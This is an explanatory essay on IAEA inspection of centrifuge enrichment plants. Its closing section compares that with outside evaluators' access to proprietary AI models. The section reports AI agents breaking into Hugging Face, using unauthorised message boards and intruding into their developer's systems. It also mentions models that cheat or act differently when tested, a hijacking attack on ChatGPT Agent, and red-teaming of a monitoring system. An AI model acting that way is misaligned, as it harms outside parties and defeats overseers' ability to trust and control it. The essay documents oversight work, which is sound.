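The large plant that Goldston and colleagues used as their example has 80 cascades. At half an hour each, one instrument would need 40 hours to check them all. In an eight-hour day the inspector could check 16, and he shouldn't let the operator choose which. If he chose at random, any particular cascade would have a one-in-five chance of being checked.

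Fixed monitors cover more pipes but still measure only the gas that reaches them. Baker and colleagues made this point about placing one monitor on the combined output of several cascades. This saves money, but inspectors would need seals or cameras if gas could leave the pipes before reaching the monitor. A monitor on a unit shut down for maintenance has no gas to measure, so the IAEA may have to send someone to look.

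Inspectors walk the hall and compare the pipes with the photographs because a yes is much more informative once they know that the pipe they measured is the only route by which product can leave. They can limit the reading to a yes or a no, but they need fairly detailed knowledge of the piping to interpret it.

Nor does a yes rule out undeclared LEU, for which inspectors need the load cells or the cylinders.

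### When a swipe reveals too much

Swipe sampling is harder to restrict to a yes or a no. Any UF6 that escapes from equipment leaves uranium particles on nearby surfaces. A laboratory can analyse the particles on a swipe individually, so it can detect a few particles of HEU among many of LEU.

The particles accumulate, which both helps and complicates the method. A header pipe contains current gas, but the dust on a ledge may come from any year since somebody last cleaned it. The laboratory may also find isotopes that show whether the plant once processed uranium recovered from spent fuel. Other material in the dust could offer hints about the machines.

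Swipes taken in one country can provide information about enrichment in another, as happened at Iran's Natanz plant. Swipes taken there in 2003 contained HEU. Iran said it had never made any and blamed contamination from imported centrifuge parts. In 2005, after comparing the HEU particles with parts from Pakistan, the IAEA found that the evidence on balance supported a foreign origin for most of the particles.

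The operator and the IAEA can limit this by agreeing beforehand where inspectors may take swipes, what the laboratory measures and what it reports. An operator can fairly ask the laboratory to leave out anything about the materials of the machines, but not to leave out HEU particles just because they are old or embarrassing, since the inspectors came to check for them. If HEU particles turn up, the IAEA needs to find out where they came from, which will probably take the inquiry well beyond the original yes or no. The operator of a new plant would be wise to welcome swipes before the plant starts up, so that both sides know what was already there.

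### Whose instrument it is

Each side has reason to distrust an instrument that the other controls. The inspector worries that the operator's instrument will give a yes whatever is in the pipe, while the operator worries that the inspector's instrument records more than it displays and that the inspector will leave with the record.

Strittmatter, Stovall and Sprinkle had to deal with the first worry in 1983, because their monitor would run unattended between inspections. They wrote that an inspector must be able to authenticate the sample, the measuring procedure and the transmission of the data. This means he has to know that the gas in the instrument comes from the process, that the instrument measures it correctly, and that the result he reads is the one the instrument produced.

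Their design dealt with much of this with routine measures. A meter showed whether gas was flowing through the monitor. Each day the instrument measured a built-in piece of uranium and compared the result with a stored value. One to four times a year, inspectors or their representatives would calibrate it with UF6 of known enrichment. Only the plant's staff would work on the process pipes, but an inspector or his representative would watch them. The monitors would stand in a separate building for the IAEA, so inspectors could reach them without entering the cascade hall.

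A daily check does not rule out a fault that somebody built in from the start, which matters because the IAEA often depends on member states to develop its equipment. The British government paid for much of the continuous monitor used at a British plant. The IAEA and Euratom took part in its trials, which gives some protection. A stronger test would be to build several identical units and let the inspectors pick one for the plant and another to take apart. The operator could examine a third to check that it stores nothing it shouldn't.

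The instrument has to be kept secure between visits, whoever builds it. At the Portsmouth gaseous diffusion plant, inspectors left their monitor in enclosures that would show any tampering. Keeping equipment at the plant under seal suits both sides because the operator can't alter it unnoticed and the inspector doesn't leave with any data in its memory.

Scales and load cells are more awkward because the operator needs them to run the plant. Durst and colleagues say the IAEA can share an operator's equipment only if it can verify the results independently. For ordinary scales, inspectors can use check weights that they keep under seal. According to the IAEA's 2019 guide, authenticated operator equipment can make the material balance significantly more accurate, so refusing to use it has a real drawback. Load cells that send data continuously are harder to verify. Goldston and colleagues reported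 in 2016 that developers were still working out the requirements for sharing those data reliably. They pointed out that without full IAEA control the load cells were not an independent source, and proposed developing flow meters that the agency could keep under its own seal.

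## How the arrangement has worked since 1983

In 2010, 27 years after the Hexapartite Safeguards Project ended, the IAEA was still inspecting most large centrifuge plants much as the project had recommended. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of the Effectiveness of Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards*, noted only some additions at Urenco's big European plants and a few exceptions elsewhere. The approach has lasted, but it is harder to say whether it has worked, because success at giving inspectors access, protecting secrets or preventing misuse does not guarantee success at the others. Public documents are fairly informative about access, but much less so about leaks and misuse.

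### Getting into the halls

In the mid-1980s, researchers tested instruments for inspectors at plants including Gronau and Almelo, which had turned inspectors away before the HSP. Urenco's staff later complained about how long inspections took, which is reassuring in one respect because it suggests that inspectors were getting in.

Britain has nuclear weapons, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not oblige it to open Capenhurst. On 3 December 1984, 22 months after the HSP ended, an MP asked which of Britain's listed civil nuclear facilities were designated for IAEA inspection, and a junior energy minister named the commercial centrifuge plants at Capenhurst and their storage areas (Hansard, 1984). Designation does not prove that inspectors entered a hall, but Urenco's staff later described them using a portable instrument on the header pipes there.

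The United States never had to keep its promise at Portsmouth, because it cancelled the centrifuge plant in 1985, before commercial production began. The other governments had accepted inspectors partly because their American competitor would have to accept them too, but for the next 25 years the United States had no commercial centrifuge hall for inspectors to enter.

When companies did start building centrifuge plants in the United States and France, equal treatment began to look harder to justify, because both countries already have nuclear weapons and inspections there do little to stop their spread. Boyer and colleagues acknowledged the argument that the IAEA could use its inspectors better in countries without nuclear weapons, but they still thought some equivalent approach was needed to avoid discrimination. Leaving out the American and French plants would revive the grievance that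 the HSP had settled.

Japan, which opened its commercial plant at Rokkasho in 1992, applied the HSP approach with "some nuances", according to Boyer and colleagues. As far as public documents show, the governments that later ran commercial centrifuge plants kept their promise to let inspectors in.

### China and Brazil

Russia took no part in the HSP, but it supplied a centrifuge plant in Shaanxi province, China. As at Almelo, the plant stood in one country and the technology came from another, so any inspector China admitted might see Russian secrets. Because China has nuclear weapons and accepted inspection voluntarily, a clean result could not show that it was not making them. The IAEA probably gained most from finding terms on which it could inspect Russian centrifuges at all. Boyer and colleagues listed China among the countries where the IAEA's approach differed from the HSP's.

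Brazil was also on that list, but its case was harder because it has no nuclear weapons, so its safeguards were compulsory. In 2004 it was preparing to open a centrifuge plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. The Arms Control Association reported that when inspectors arrived in April, officials let them near the plant and let them monitor uranium arriving and leaving, but barred them from viewing many of the centrifuge components. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) dated the first refusal about two months earlier and noted that the IAEA was then inspecting ten other centrifuge facilities.

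Brazilian officials admitted hiding parts of the plant. According to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites*, they argued that Brazil did not have to disclose every detail of the process. They said the centrifuges were new and that competitors would like to see them. They could also cite Article III of the treaty, which requires safeguards to avoid hampering a country's economic and technological development. The IAEA wanted to see more of the centrifuges to make sure nobody was diverting material to a weapons programme.

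In September Brazil offered a compromise. It would keep panels about two metres high around the machines but lower them slightly so that inspectors could see the tubes running to and from the centrifuges. On 19 October inspectors saw pipes and valves, but the panels hid other components. IAEA technicians returned from 16 to 18 November to verify the plant's design. NTI's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions* dates the settlement to November, although an IAEA spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that the agency was still assessing how it would inspect the plant. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reported that the IAEA had accepted the deal.

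If inspectors could follow all the pipes at Resende and measure the gas inside, they had what they most needed to rule out HEU production. But the panels presumably kept them from seeing whether another pipe ran behind them, and from counting the centrifuge casings. In an unscreened hall, a visitor can compare that count with the capacity the state has declared.

The secrecy also hurt Brazil. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* described persistent rumours that the panels hid a design obtained covertly from Urenco in Germany or from Pakistan. Brazil's science minister said the technology was "100 percent Brazilian". He may well have been right, but Brazil could not easily prove it without showing the machines.

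In October 2004, *Science* published a sharper criticism, *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, which warned that the outcome would set a precedent for any other treaty member that built an enrichment plant. The HSP governments had wanted the same terms for every technology holder, but Brazil had shown that a newcomer could hold out for its own terms.

Resende also illustrates the objection that inspectors can enter only as far as the state lets them. Brazil kept them from seeing much of the plant for months, and the IAEA eventually accepted less than it had asked for. The IAEA does have some leverage, because other governments can see a refusal and draw their own conclusions. If the agency cannot verify that a state has diverted no declared material, its Board of Governors can also report the state to the UN Security Council. An operator who secretly misuses a plant faces none of this pressure until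 someone detects the misuse.

At an IAEA symposium in 2006, L.J. Keen, president of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, went further and argued that North Korea's exit from the non-proliferation regime had shown how effective safeguards are seen to be at detecting weapons work. A state does have more reason to leave if it thinks inspectors will find something. But North Korea tested a nuclear weapon that same month, so the perceived effectiveness of safeguards had not stopped it from building one.

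### What the record says about leaks

There appears to be no public report of an inspector passing on centrifuge secrets learned in a cascade hall. This is encouraging, but the record could easily look the same if each visit carried a small chance of a leak.

Suppose inspectors have made 1,000 entries without a leak. This is a plausible figure for Urenco's three European plants, which at 4 to 12 visits each a year would have had between 480 and 1,440 in forty years. If each entry had a 0.3% chance of causing a leak, the probability of seeing none would be

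(1 − 0.003)^1,000 = about 5%.

The record is therefore good evidence that the chance of a leak is below 0.3% per visit. But if inspectors visited ten plants 12 times a year, a 0.3% chance would still mean a leak about every three years, which would be far too often for centrifuge designs.

The calculation also assumes that every leak becomes public. If only half do, the record is compatible with a chance of 0.6%. A leak can stay hidden from the public for a long time even when a colleague notices it. In the 1970s Frits Veerman, who worked with Abdul Qadeer Khan, reported internally that he had seen secret centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. According to the WISE Uranium Project's *Current Issues*, a compilation of news about European nuclear plants, the Dutch Whistleblowers Authority concluded in 2020 that Veerman's employer had plausibly put him at a disadvantage for reporting it.

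Limits on inspectors would not have stopped Khan, who was an insider. An escorted visitor on a fixed route is probably a small risk by comparison.

Some evidence suggests that Urenco shares this view. By 2024 the company had agreed to turn a decommissioned centrifuge plant at Capenhurst into a centre for training inspectors and testing their equipment. It would probably not have agreed if its experience with inspectors had been bad, though it risks less by admitting them to an old plant than to a working one.

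The centre may also ease the conflict between access and secrecy. Inspectors need to practise and engineers need to test instruments on real pipes, but a working cascade hall is a poor place for either. Urenco's *Centre of excellence for non-proliferation and safeguards announced* (2024) calls the centre the only facility of its kind in the world. Its partners are the IAEA and the British, Dutch, German and US governments. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi unveiled a plaque there in August 2024, and World Nuclear News' *IAEA Centre of Excellence launched at Capenhurst* reported that Urenco expected the centre to be fully operational in 2025. That forecast does not establish that the centre opened fully on time.

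### Larger plants and the revised approach

By the mid-2000s the IAEA was reconsidering the HSP's terms. Its 2006 symposium included a session on enrichment, and K. Naito contributed a retrospective on the HSP. According to the summary in the IAEA's *Addressing Verification Challenges* (2007), the HSP had developed its approach in a "radically different" political and technological setting. Participants wanted better ways to promptly detect the removal of declared uranium and to detect undeclared production of both HEU and LEU. The summary described the approaches they proposed as notably consistent.

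Plant size was one reason for the change. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010), in *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues*, estimated how much inspection would be needed at plants of different sizes if they all made uranium enriched to 5%. The ceiling on inspection days in the table comes from applying the formula in the IAEA's model agreement to the same plants.

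| | 500 tonnes of separative work a year | 3,000 tonnes | 9,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in the yearly uranium-235 balance | 13 kg | 79 kg | 236 kg |
| Measurements a year for a 50% chance of detection | 72 | 429 | 1,284 |
| Laboratory samples among them | 20 | 119 | 356 |
| Ceiling on inspection days | 174 | 541 | 1,423 |

The largest plant has 18 times the capacity of the smallest and needs about 18 times as many measurements, but its limit on inspection days is only about eight times as high. The IAEA may also run out of money before its inspectors reach that limit. Since 1985 its member states have mostly allowed its budget to grow no faster than inflation, while the number of facilities under safeguards has risen.

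The first row is more worrying because a significant quantity of LEU (75 kg of uranium-235) is nearly six times the uncertainty at the smallest plant but slightly less than the uncertainty at the 3,000-tonne plant. The accounts alone therefore give much weaker assurance at larger plants, even when everyone weighs and records the uranium correctly.

LFUA also works less well at larger plants. Boyer and colleagues concluded that unannounced inspections are a workable way to detect HEU production only if the plant would need about 20 to 30 days to make a significant quantity, which is likely only at small plants. This is a fair criticism of the 1983 rule as it stands, and the usual response is to add instruments that monitor the plant between visits.

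The IAEA also needed to deal with undeclared LEU, which the HSP's approach had not explicitly covered. Its new model approach added short-notice random inspections and the "mailbox" for cylinder records. Curtis (2007) assessed the changes in *An Inspector's Assessment of the New Model Safeguards Approach for Enrichment Plants*. Urenco's plant at Gronau hosted a trial, which Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues (2009) called successful in *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay of UF6 Feed, Product*. Such a trial can show that the operator can file the records and inspectors can check them, but not how the system would perform against a government trying to defeat it.

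Better instruments could save inspectors a great deal of work. Boyer and colleagues calculated in their study of inspection frequency that the 3,000-tonne plant would need 20 laboratory samples a year instead of 119 if a system combining enrichment monitors with the operator's scales met its design targets. If continuous monitoring gave inspectors enough confidence, they could collect even fewer samples, on four to seven unannounced visits a year. The number of visits would be much the same as in 1983, but inspectors would rely on them less to catch violations and more to check the instruments for faults and tampering.

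Operators would then worry about the data leaving the plant. One proposal was to send the IAEA only a colour code each day, from green when everything was working to red when too much data was missing to verify anything. Inspectors would get the measurements later, and until then they would depend on a signal they could not check. Losing data would also matter more at a large plant. Boyer and colleagues calculated that losing one week's data would leave inspectors unable to account for about 96 cylinders at a 9,000-tonne plant, compared with eight at a 500-tonne one.

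*New Measures Safeguard Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* describes a mock feed and withdrawal station that engineers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built to see what such data would look like in normal and abnormal operation. Goldston and colleagues want the IAEA to tailor the instruments to each plant, because a small plant does not need everything a large one does.

Safeguards have also become less uniform from country to country. Since the early 2000s the IAEA has gradually moved from standard approaches for each type of plant to approaches designed for each state. This change lets the agency concentrate on the places that worry it most, but also weakens the HSP's promise of equal treatment, since two identical plants might receive different numbers of visits if their governments have different records.

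Urenco is still expanding its plants. In 2023 it announced an expansion of about 750,000 SWU a year at Almelo, which it expected to start operating around 2027. In October 2025 it announced another hall there of about the same capacity, to start from 2030. Together these additions have about one and a half times the capacity of the 1,000-tonne plant that the IAEA used as its example in 1985. Urenco is also adding 700,000 SWU a year in New Mexico, where the first new cascade started production in May 2025.

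The New Mexico plant is also moving to higher enrichment. On 11 December 2025 it completed its first production run at 8.5%, according to the WISE Uranium Project's *Urenco USA uranium enrichment plant (USA)*. Its licence allows enrichment up to just under 10%, and Urenco planned to begin commercial production above 5% in mid-2026. In 2023 the company told the US regulator it intended to seek permission to enrich up to 20% in a new facility.

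Product at 8.5% is well below the 20% limit that inspectors check for, so a simple yes-or-no measurement would still work. But enriching it to HEU would take less separative work, so timely detection matters more. The IAEA's model agreement partly accounts for this by setting stricter terms for plants that handle uranium enriched above 5%. The notice for a routine inspection drops from a week to 24 hours, and the yearly ceiling can't be lower than 450 inspection days. The New Mexico plant is in a country with nuclear weapons, where inspection is voluntary, so these terms would matter most if Urenco's Dutch and German plants made the same change.

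### Whether anyone misused a plant

There also appears to be no public report of an operator misusing a centrifuge plant covered by LFUA. This is weaker evidence than a lack of accident reports would be, because the Dutch nuclear regulator publishes even minor safety events at Almelo. For 2021, the WISE Uranium Project lists an overfilled cylinder and wastewater enriched above the permitted level. The IAEA publishes its conclusions about whole states, but no comparable account of each visit to a cascade hall. If inspectors found an unexpected pipe and the operator explained it satisfactorily a week later, the public would probably never hear of it.

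Suppose, though, that any serious violation inspectors caught would become public. What a clean record then tells us depends on how long the violation would have lasted. Take someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that an operator will misuse a plant for one month in a given year. Twelve random visits by inspectors who overlook nothing would miss it 35% of the time. After a year with no violation reported, the chance that one happened falls to

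(0.10 × 0.35) / (0.10 × 0.35 + 0.90) = 3.7%.

For a violation lasting two days, which the visits would miss 94% of the time, the chance falls only from 10% to 9.5%.

A longer record of visits makes slow misuse much easier to detect. If an operator broke the rules for one month in each of ten years, there would be about a 1 in 34,000 chance that none of the 120 visits fell during those months. If he broke them on only two days each year, the chance of missing him would be about even, although swipe samples might still reveal the misuse later.

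None of this shows that LFUA deterred anyone. Urenco's three governments had strong reasons not to misuse the plants even without inspectors, and each could see what was happening in the shared enterprise. A plant that nobody wanted to misuse would have the same clean record as one where inspections had deterred misuse. To tell the difference, an outsider would need evidence that a government had considered misuse and dropped the idea because of the visits, and a government would have good reason to keep that secret.

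Access to declared halls also doesn't help inspectors find an undeclared one. In 1991, inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which had been under IAEA safeguards for years. The IAEA responded with its *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), and by March 2024, 142 states had an Additional Protocol in force. Brazil had none at the time of the Resende dispute.

LFUA still makes a secret programme harder. A government that can't safely make HEU in its declared plant has to build another, and must find centrifuges, staff and uranium for it without anyone noticing. But its engineers gain useful experience at the declared plant, and visits to the cascade hall can't prevent that. John Carlson, who then headed Australia's safeguards office, told the 2006 symposium that the IAEA's conclusion that a state has no undeclared activities should be soundly based but could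 never be certain.

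## What outside evaluators may see of a proprietary AI model

An AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. The developer sets them by training, and they determine how the model responds to what a user types. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, let customers use their models over the internet but keep the weights on computers they control. An outsider who wants to know whether such a model is dangerous has to ask the developer for nearly everything beyond what a paying customer gets.

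### What developers protect

An evaluator could read a large model's weights off a screen for a year and leave with nothing useful, but with the right permissions could copy the whole file in an afternoon. Training methods are much easier to remember, since a technique that makes training much cheaper may fit into two sentences, and an evaluator who hears it in conversation can't be made to forget it. Developers can lock up the weights, but to protect their methods they have to control whom their staff talk to and what visitors publish.

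Developers also protect their training data, architecture (how a model's parts fit together), unreleased models, and customers' conversations. Unlike the rest, the conversations are the customers' secrets, so a developer shouldn't disclose them to get a better audit.

As with centrifuges, keeping these secrets can protect a company's income, public safety, or both. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic said it could not publish everything about its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. The cost of a training run is a purely commercial secret, while the exact workings of the filters that stop a model from helping with a biological weapon are secret mainly for safety. Weights are secret for both reasons, since a rival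 who stole them could sell the product without paying to develop it, and a criminal could train away the model's refusals.

The evidence an evaluator needs can also be a trade secret. For example, how a developer rewarded a model during training is valuable to competitors, and it may also be the best explanation of why the model cheats. In Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a person familiar with the companies' past dealings with evaluators said this overlap had led to disputes and redactions.

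Evaluators have to protect their test questions and the secrets of competing companies. If a developer gets the questions, its next model may train on them, and a good score will then mean very little. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise behind the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assessed the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. Not all METR staff see what these developers share. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

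### From a customer's view to the weights

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, proposed that developers keep the weights but offer researchers a special interface with deeper access than customers get. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors with black-box access, who see only a model's inputs and outputs, could not audit it properly. They wanted auditors to also have white-box access, which covers the weights and internal workings, and information about how the developer had built and tested the model.

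*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum needed for an informative audit. Such access gives direct evidence about the actual system, works regardless of the system's internals, and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with the view that a rigorous audit needs deeper access. Neither position settles how much risk of a leak the extra rigour is worth.

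In January 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposed three levels of access: black-box with minimal information, grey-box with substantial information, and white-box with comprehensive information. It suggested white-box access when a model's capabilities jump sharply, when the decision to release depends on the evaluation, or when privacy-preserving tools can support such access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts source code, training data and internal test results in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, because an evaluator could have all of these without seeing any weights, or the reverse.

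| Access | What an evaluator can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | That the model can do something, because it did it | That it never will |
| Grey-box, such as the probability of each word | How close the model came to answering differently | What produced those probabilities |
| White-box | Whether attacks that use the model's internals succeed, and which internal patterns accompany bad behaviour | What most of the patterns mean |
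| Fine-tuning (further training) | What a customer or thief could teach the model with modest effort | What someone with more skill or data could teach it |
| A version without safeguards | What the underlying model is able to do | Whether the safeguards would stop it |
| Internal documents | What the developer tested, knew and decided | Whether the documents are complete |
| On-site presence | How staff actually work, with a chance to follow up quickly | Whatever lies outside the agreed rooms, systems and people |

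Black-box testing can miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves in a fraction f of conversations, the chance that n random tests all find no failure is (1 − f)^n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, an evaluator can be about 95% confident that f is below 0.03%. If customers held 100 million conversations a day, a rate just under that would still mean almost 30,000 failures a day. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way when it detects a test. More tests without a failure would lower the 0.03% bound, but they wouldn't correct for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

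Outside testers can still find serious problems with fairly limited access. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI gave the center early access so that it could learn how the system's parts fitted together. The testers found two security flaws, which they at first thought were useless to an attacker. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time.

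An evaluator needs access to both the finished product and a version without safeguards. If the finished product refuses to help with an attack, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or its safeguards blocked the answer. Testing the version without safeguards can show that the model has the skill, but not how hard it would be to get the same help from the finished product.

Developers have let outsiders test models before release for some years. According to *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI has given testers early checkpoints, which are versions saved during development, since the launch of GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company said that testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. The launch candidates matter because the public will not use the early versions. Deeper access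 has been much rarer. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes access to internals, source code and training data as highly limited, and all outside access as being at the developer's discretion.

Outside evaluators have had somewhat easier access to documents. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, it read the unredacted version and a draft of a critical review by Anthropic's staff, and interviewed key employees. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that the public could not and got answers to more than two dozen questions. An evaluator with this kind of access can judge whether a company's argument follows from its evidence, but has to run its own tests to find out whether the evidence is right.

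In 2026 a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, later did the same at OpenAI, again for three weeks. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities.

### Running a test that neither side can read

Suppose a government laboratory wants to test how a model answers dangerous questions about pathogens. The laboratory won't give the developer the questions, and the developer won't give the laboratory the model's weights. They could still run the test in a secure enclave, an isolated part of a processor whose memory is designed to be unreadable even to the computer's owner.

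1. Both sides agree on a program that will put the questions to the model and report only an agreed result.
2. The developer encrypts the weights, and the laboratory encrypts the questions.
3. The enclave loads the program and issues a signed digital fingerprint of it.
4. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the agreed program, and only then sends the enclave the key to its own file.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the result and erases everything else.

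OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools, tried such an arrangement with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. The pilot used a small public model in place of a valuable one, so it is better evidence that the steps work than that a developer would trust them with the weights of its best model.

Limiting how much data leaves an enclave protects a model's weights very well, because the weights are large. If they fill one terabyte and the enclave releases at most one megabyte a day, an evaluator who used the whole allowance to copy them would need a million days, or about 2,700 years. The same limit would do almost nothing to protect training methods, since a megabyte holds several hundred pages of text.

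The fingerprint shows which program ran, and it can show which file of weights the program used, but not that customers are using the same file. That would require the developer to commit in advance to a fingerprint of the deployed model, and someone to check the computers that serve it. Both sides also have to trust the maker of the chip. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken some enclaves, and here the hardware sits in the developer's building. Cryptographers can replace some of this trust with a mathematical proof that a hidden model produced a given answer, but making the proof takes far more computing than running the model, so it remains impractical for the largest models.

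An evaluator who receives only a score can't follow up on a strange answer. This may be why most deep access so far has used an older method, in which the evaluator works at the developer's premises, on the developer's machines, under a contract.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, describes the terms of access in unusual detail.

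The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed. OpenAI also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. That left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's systems, which went on after 13 July. The investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or how good OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were.

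OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August, when it supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The two sets overlapped, so the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts in total.

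The evaluators could not pull data from OpenAI's systems themselves, so they needed another way to tell whether their set of transcripts was complete. They took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The check was clever because anyone who left out a transcript would also have had to remove its messages from the board's record, but OpenAI had supplied both the transcripts and that record.

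Wijk and colleagues spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but they could not query the model mainly responsible. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the agents had done but could not test what they would do in slightly different circumstances. METR had asked in general for more access than this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that it wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

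Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (pieces of words), so nobody could read them all in six days. The investigators used another OpenAI model to do most of the reading. OpenAI gave them about $400,000 of free use, raised their speed limit tenfold and switched off filters that had got in the way. The investigators could not rule out that this model, which had taken part in the attack, had misled them.

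OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report apart from the broad scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others. They said the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise in the report. They took no payment, but they acknowledged keeping in mind that a report could discourage developers from inviting anyone next time, which is a reasonable worry because they can get access only by invitation.

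### What governments can require

The European Union has gone furthest. Since August 2026, Article 92 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, either to judge compliance when the information it has received is insufficient or to investigate a risk on a European scale. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations. It can request access through the interface programmers use to send a model questions, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights, though "further appropriate technical means" is broad enough for the Commission to ask for them. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

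The Commission's request must give reasons and a deadline, so the developer knows that an evaluation is coming. Article 92 gives the Commission no right to enter a building. Other EU law lets the authorities that check ordinary products inspect premises unannounced, and the AI Act as adopted in 2024 gave the Commission similar powers over some AI products that a developer builds on its own model. Those powers apply to the product and are separate from the evaluation of the underlying model.

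In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of AI developers from 2028. The two parties normally schedule an audit, and an auditor who wanted to arrive unannounced would need a clear right to do so.

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, leading developers signed an accord at the White House. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the accord as encouraging them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, so evaluators cannot use it to demand entry. When the companies signed, it was still undecided who would pay the evaluators and how much they could see.

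### Evaluators who work inside

Anthropic had already promised in September to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with continuing access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September. The two companies have since interpreted the promise differently.

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture first. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Anthropic would pay for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. This seems at odds with Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators, which Infobae reported as economic independence from the company they examine, expertise, sufficient access, and freedom to publish.

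METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October, meets those conditions much better. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, though it can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

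On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it promised access to model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, "based on what each evaluation needs". Each organisation has its own terms. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and may set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study the models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

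Apollo has six people and four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article cited come from Apollo's own announcement. The article also pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

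The rules on talking to staff have drawn the most criticism. OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance, and if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards yet existed for such work, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

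The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also restrict publication. Apollo can't publish what it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but concluded that it fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. On the published terms he is right, because an employee who could talk only to approved colleagues would find it hard to do his job.

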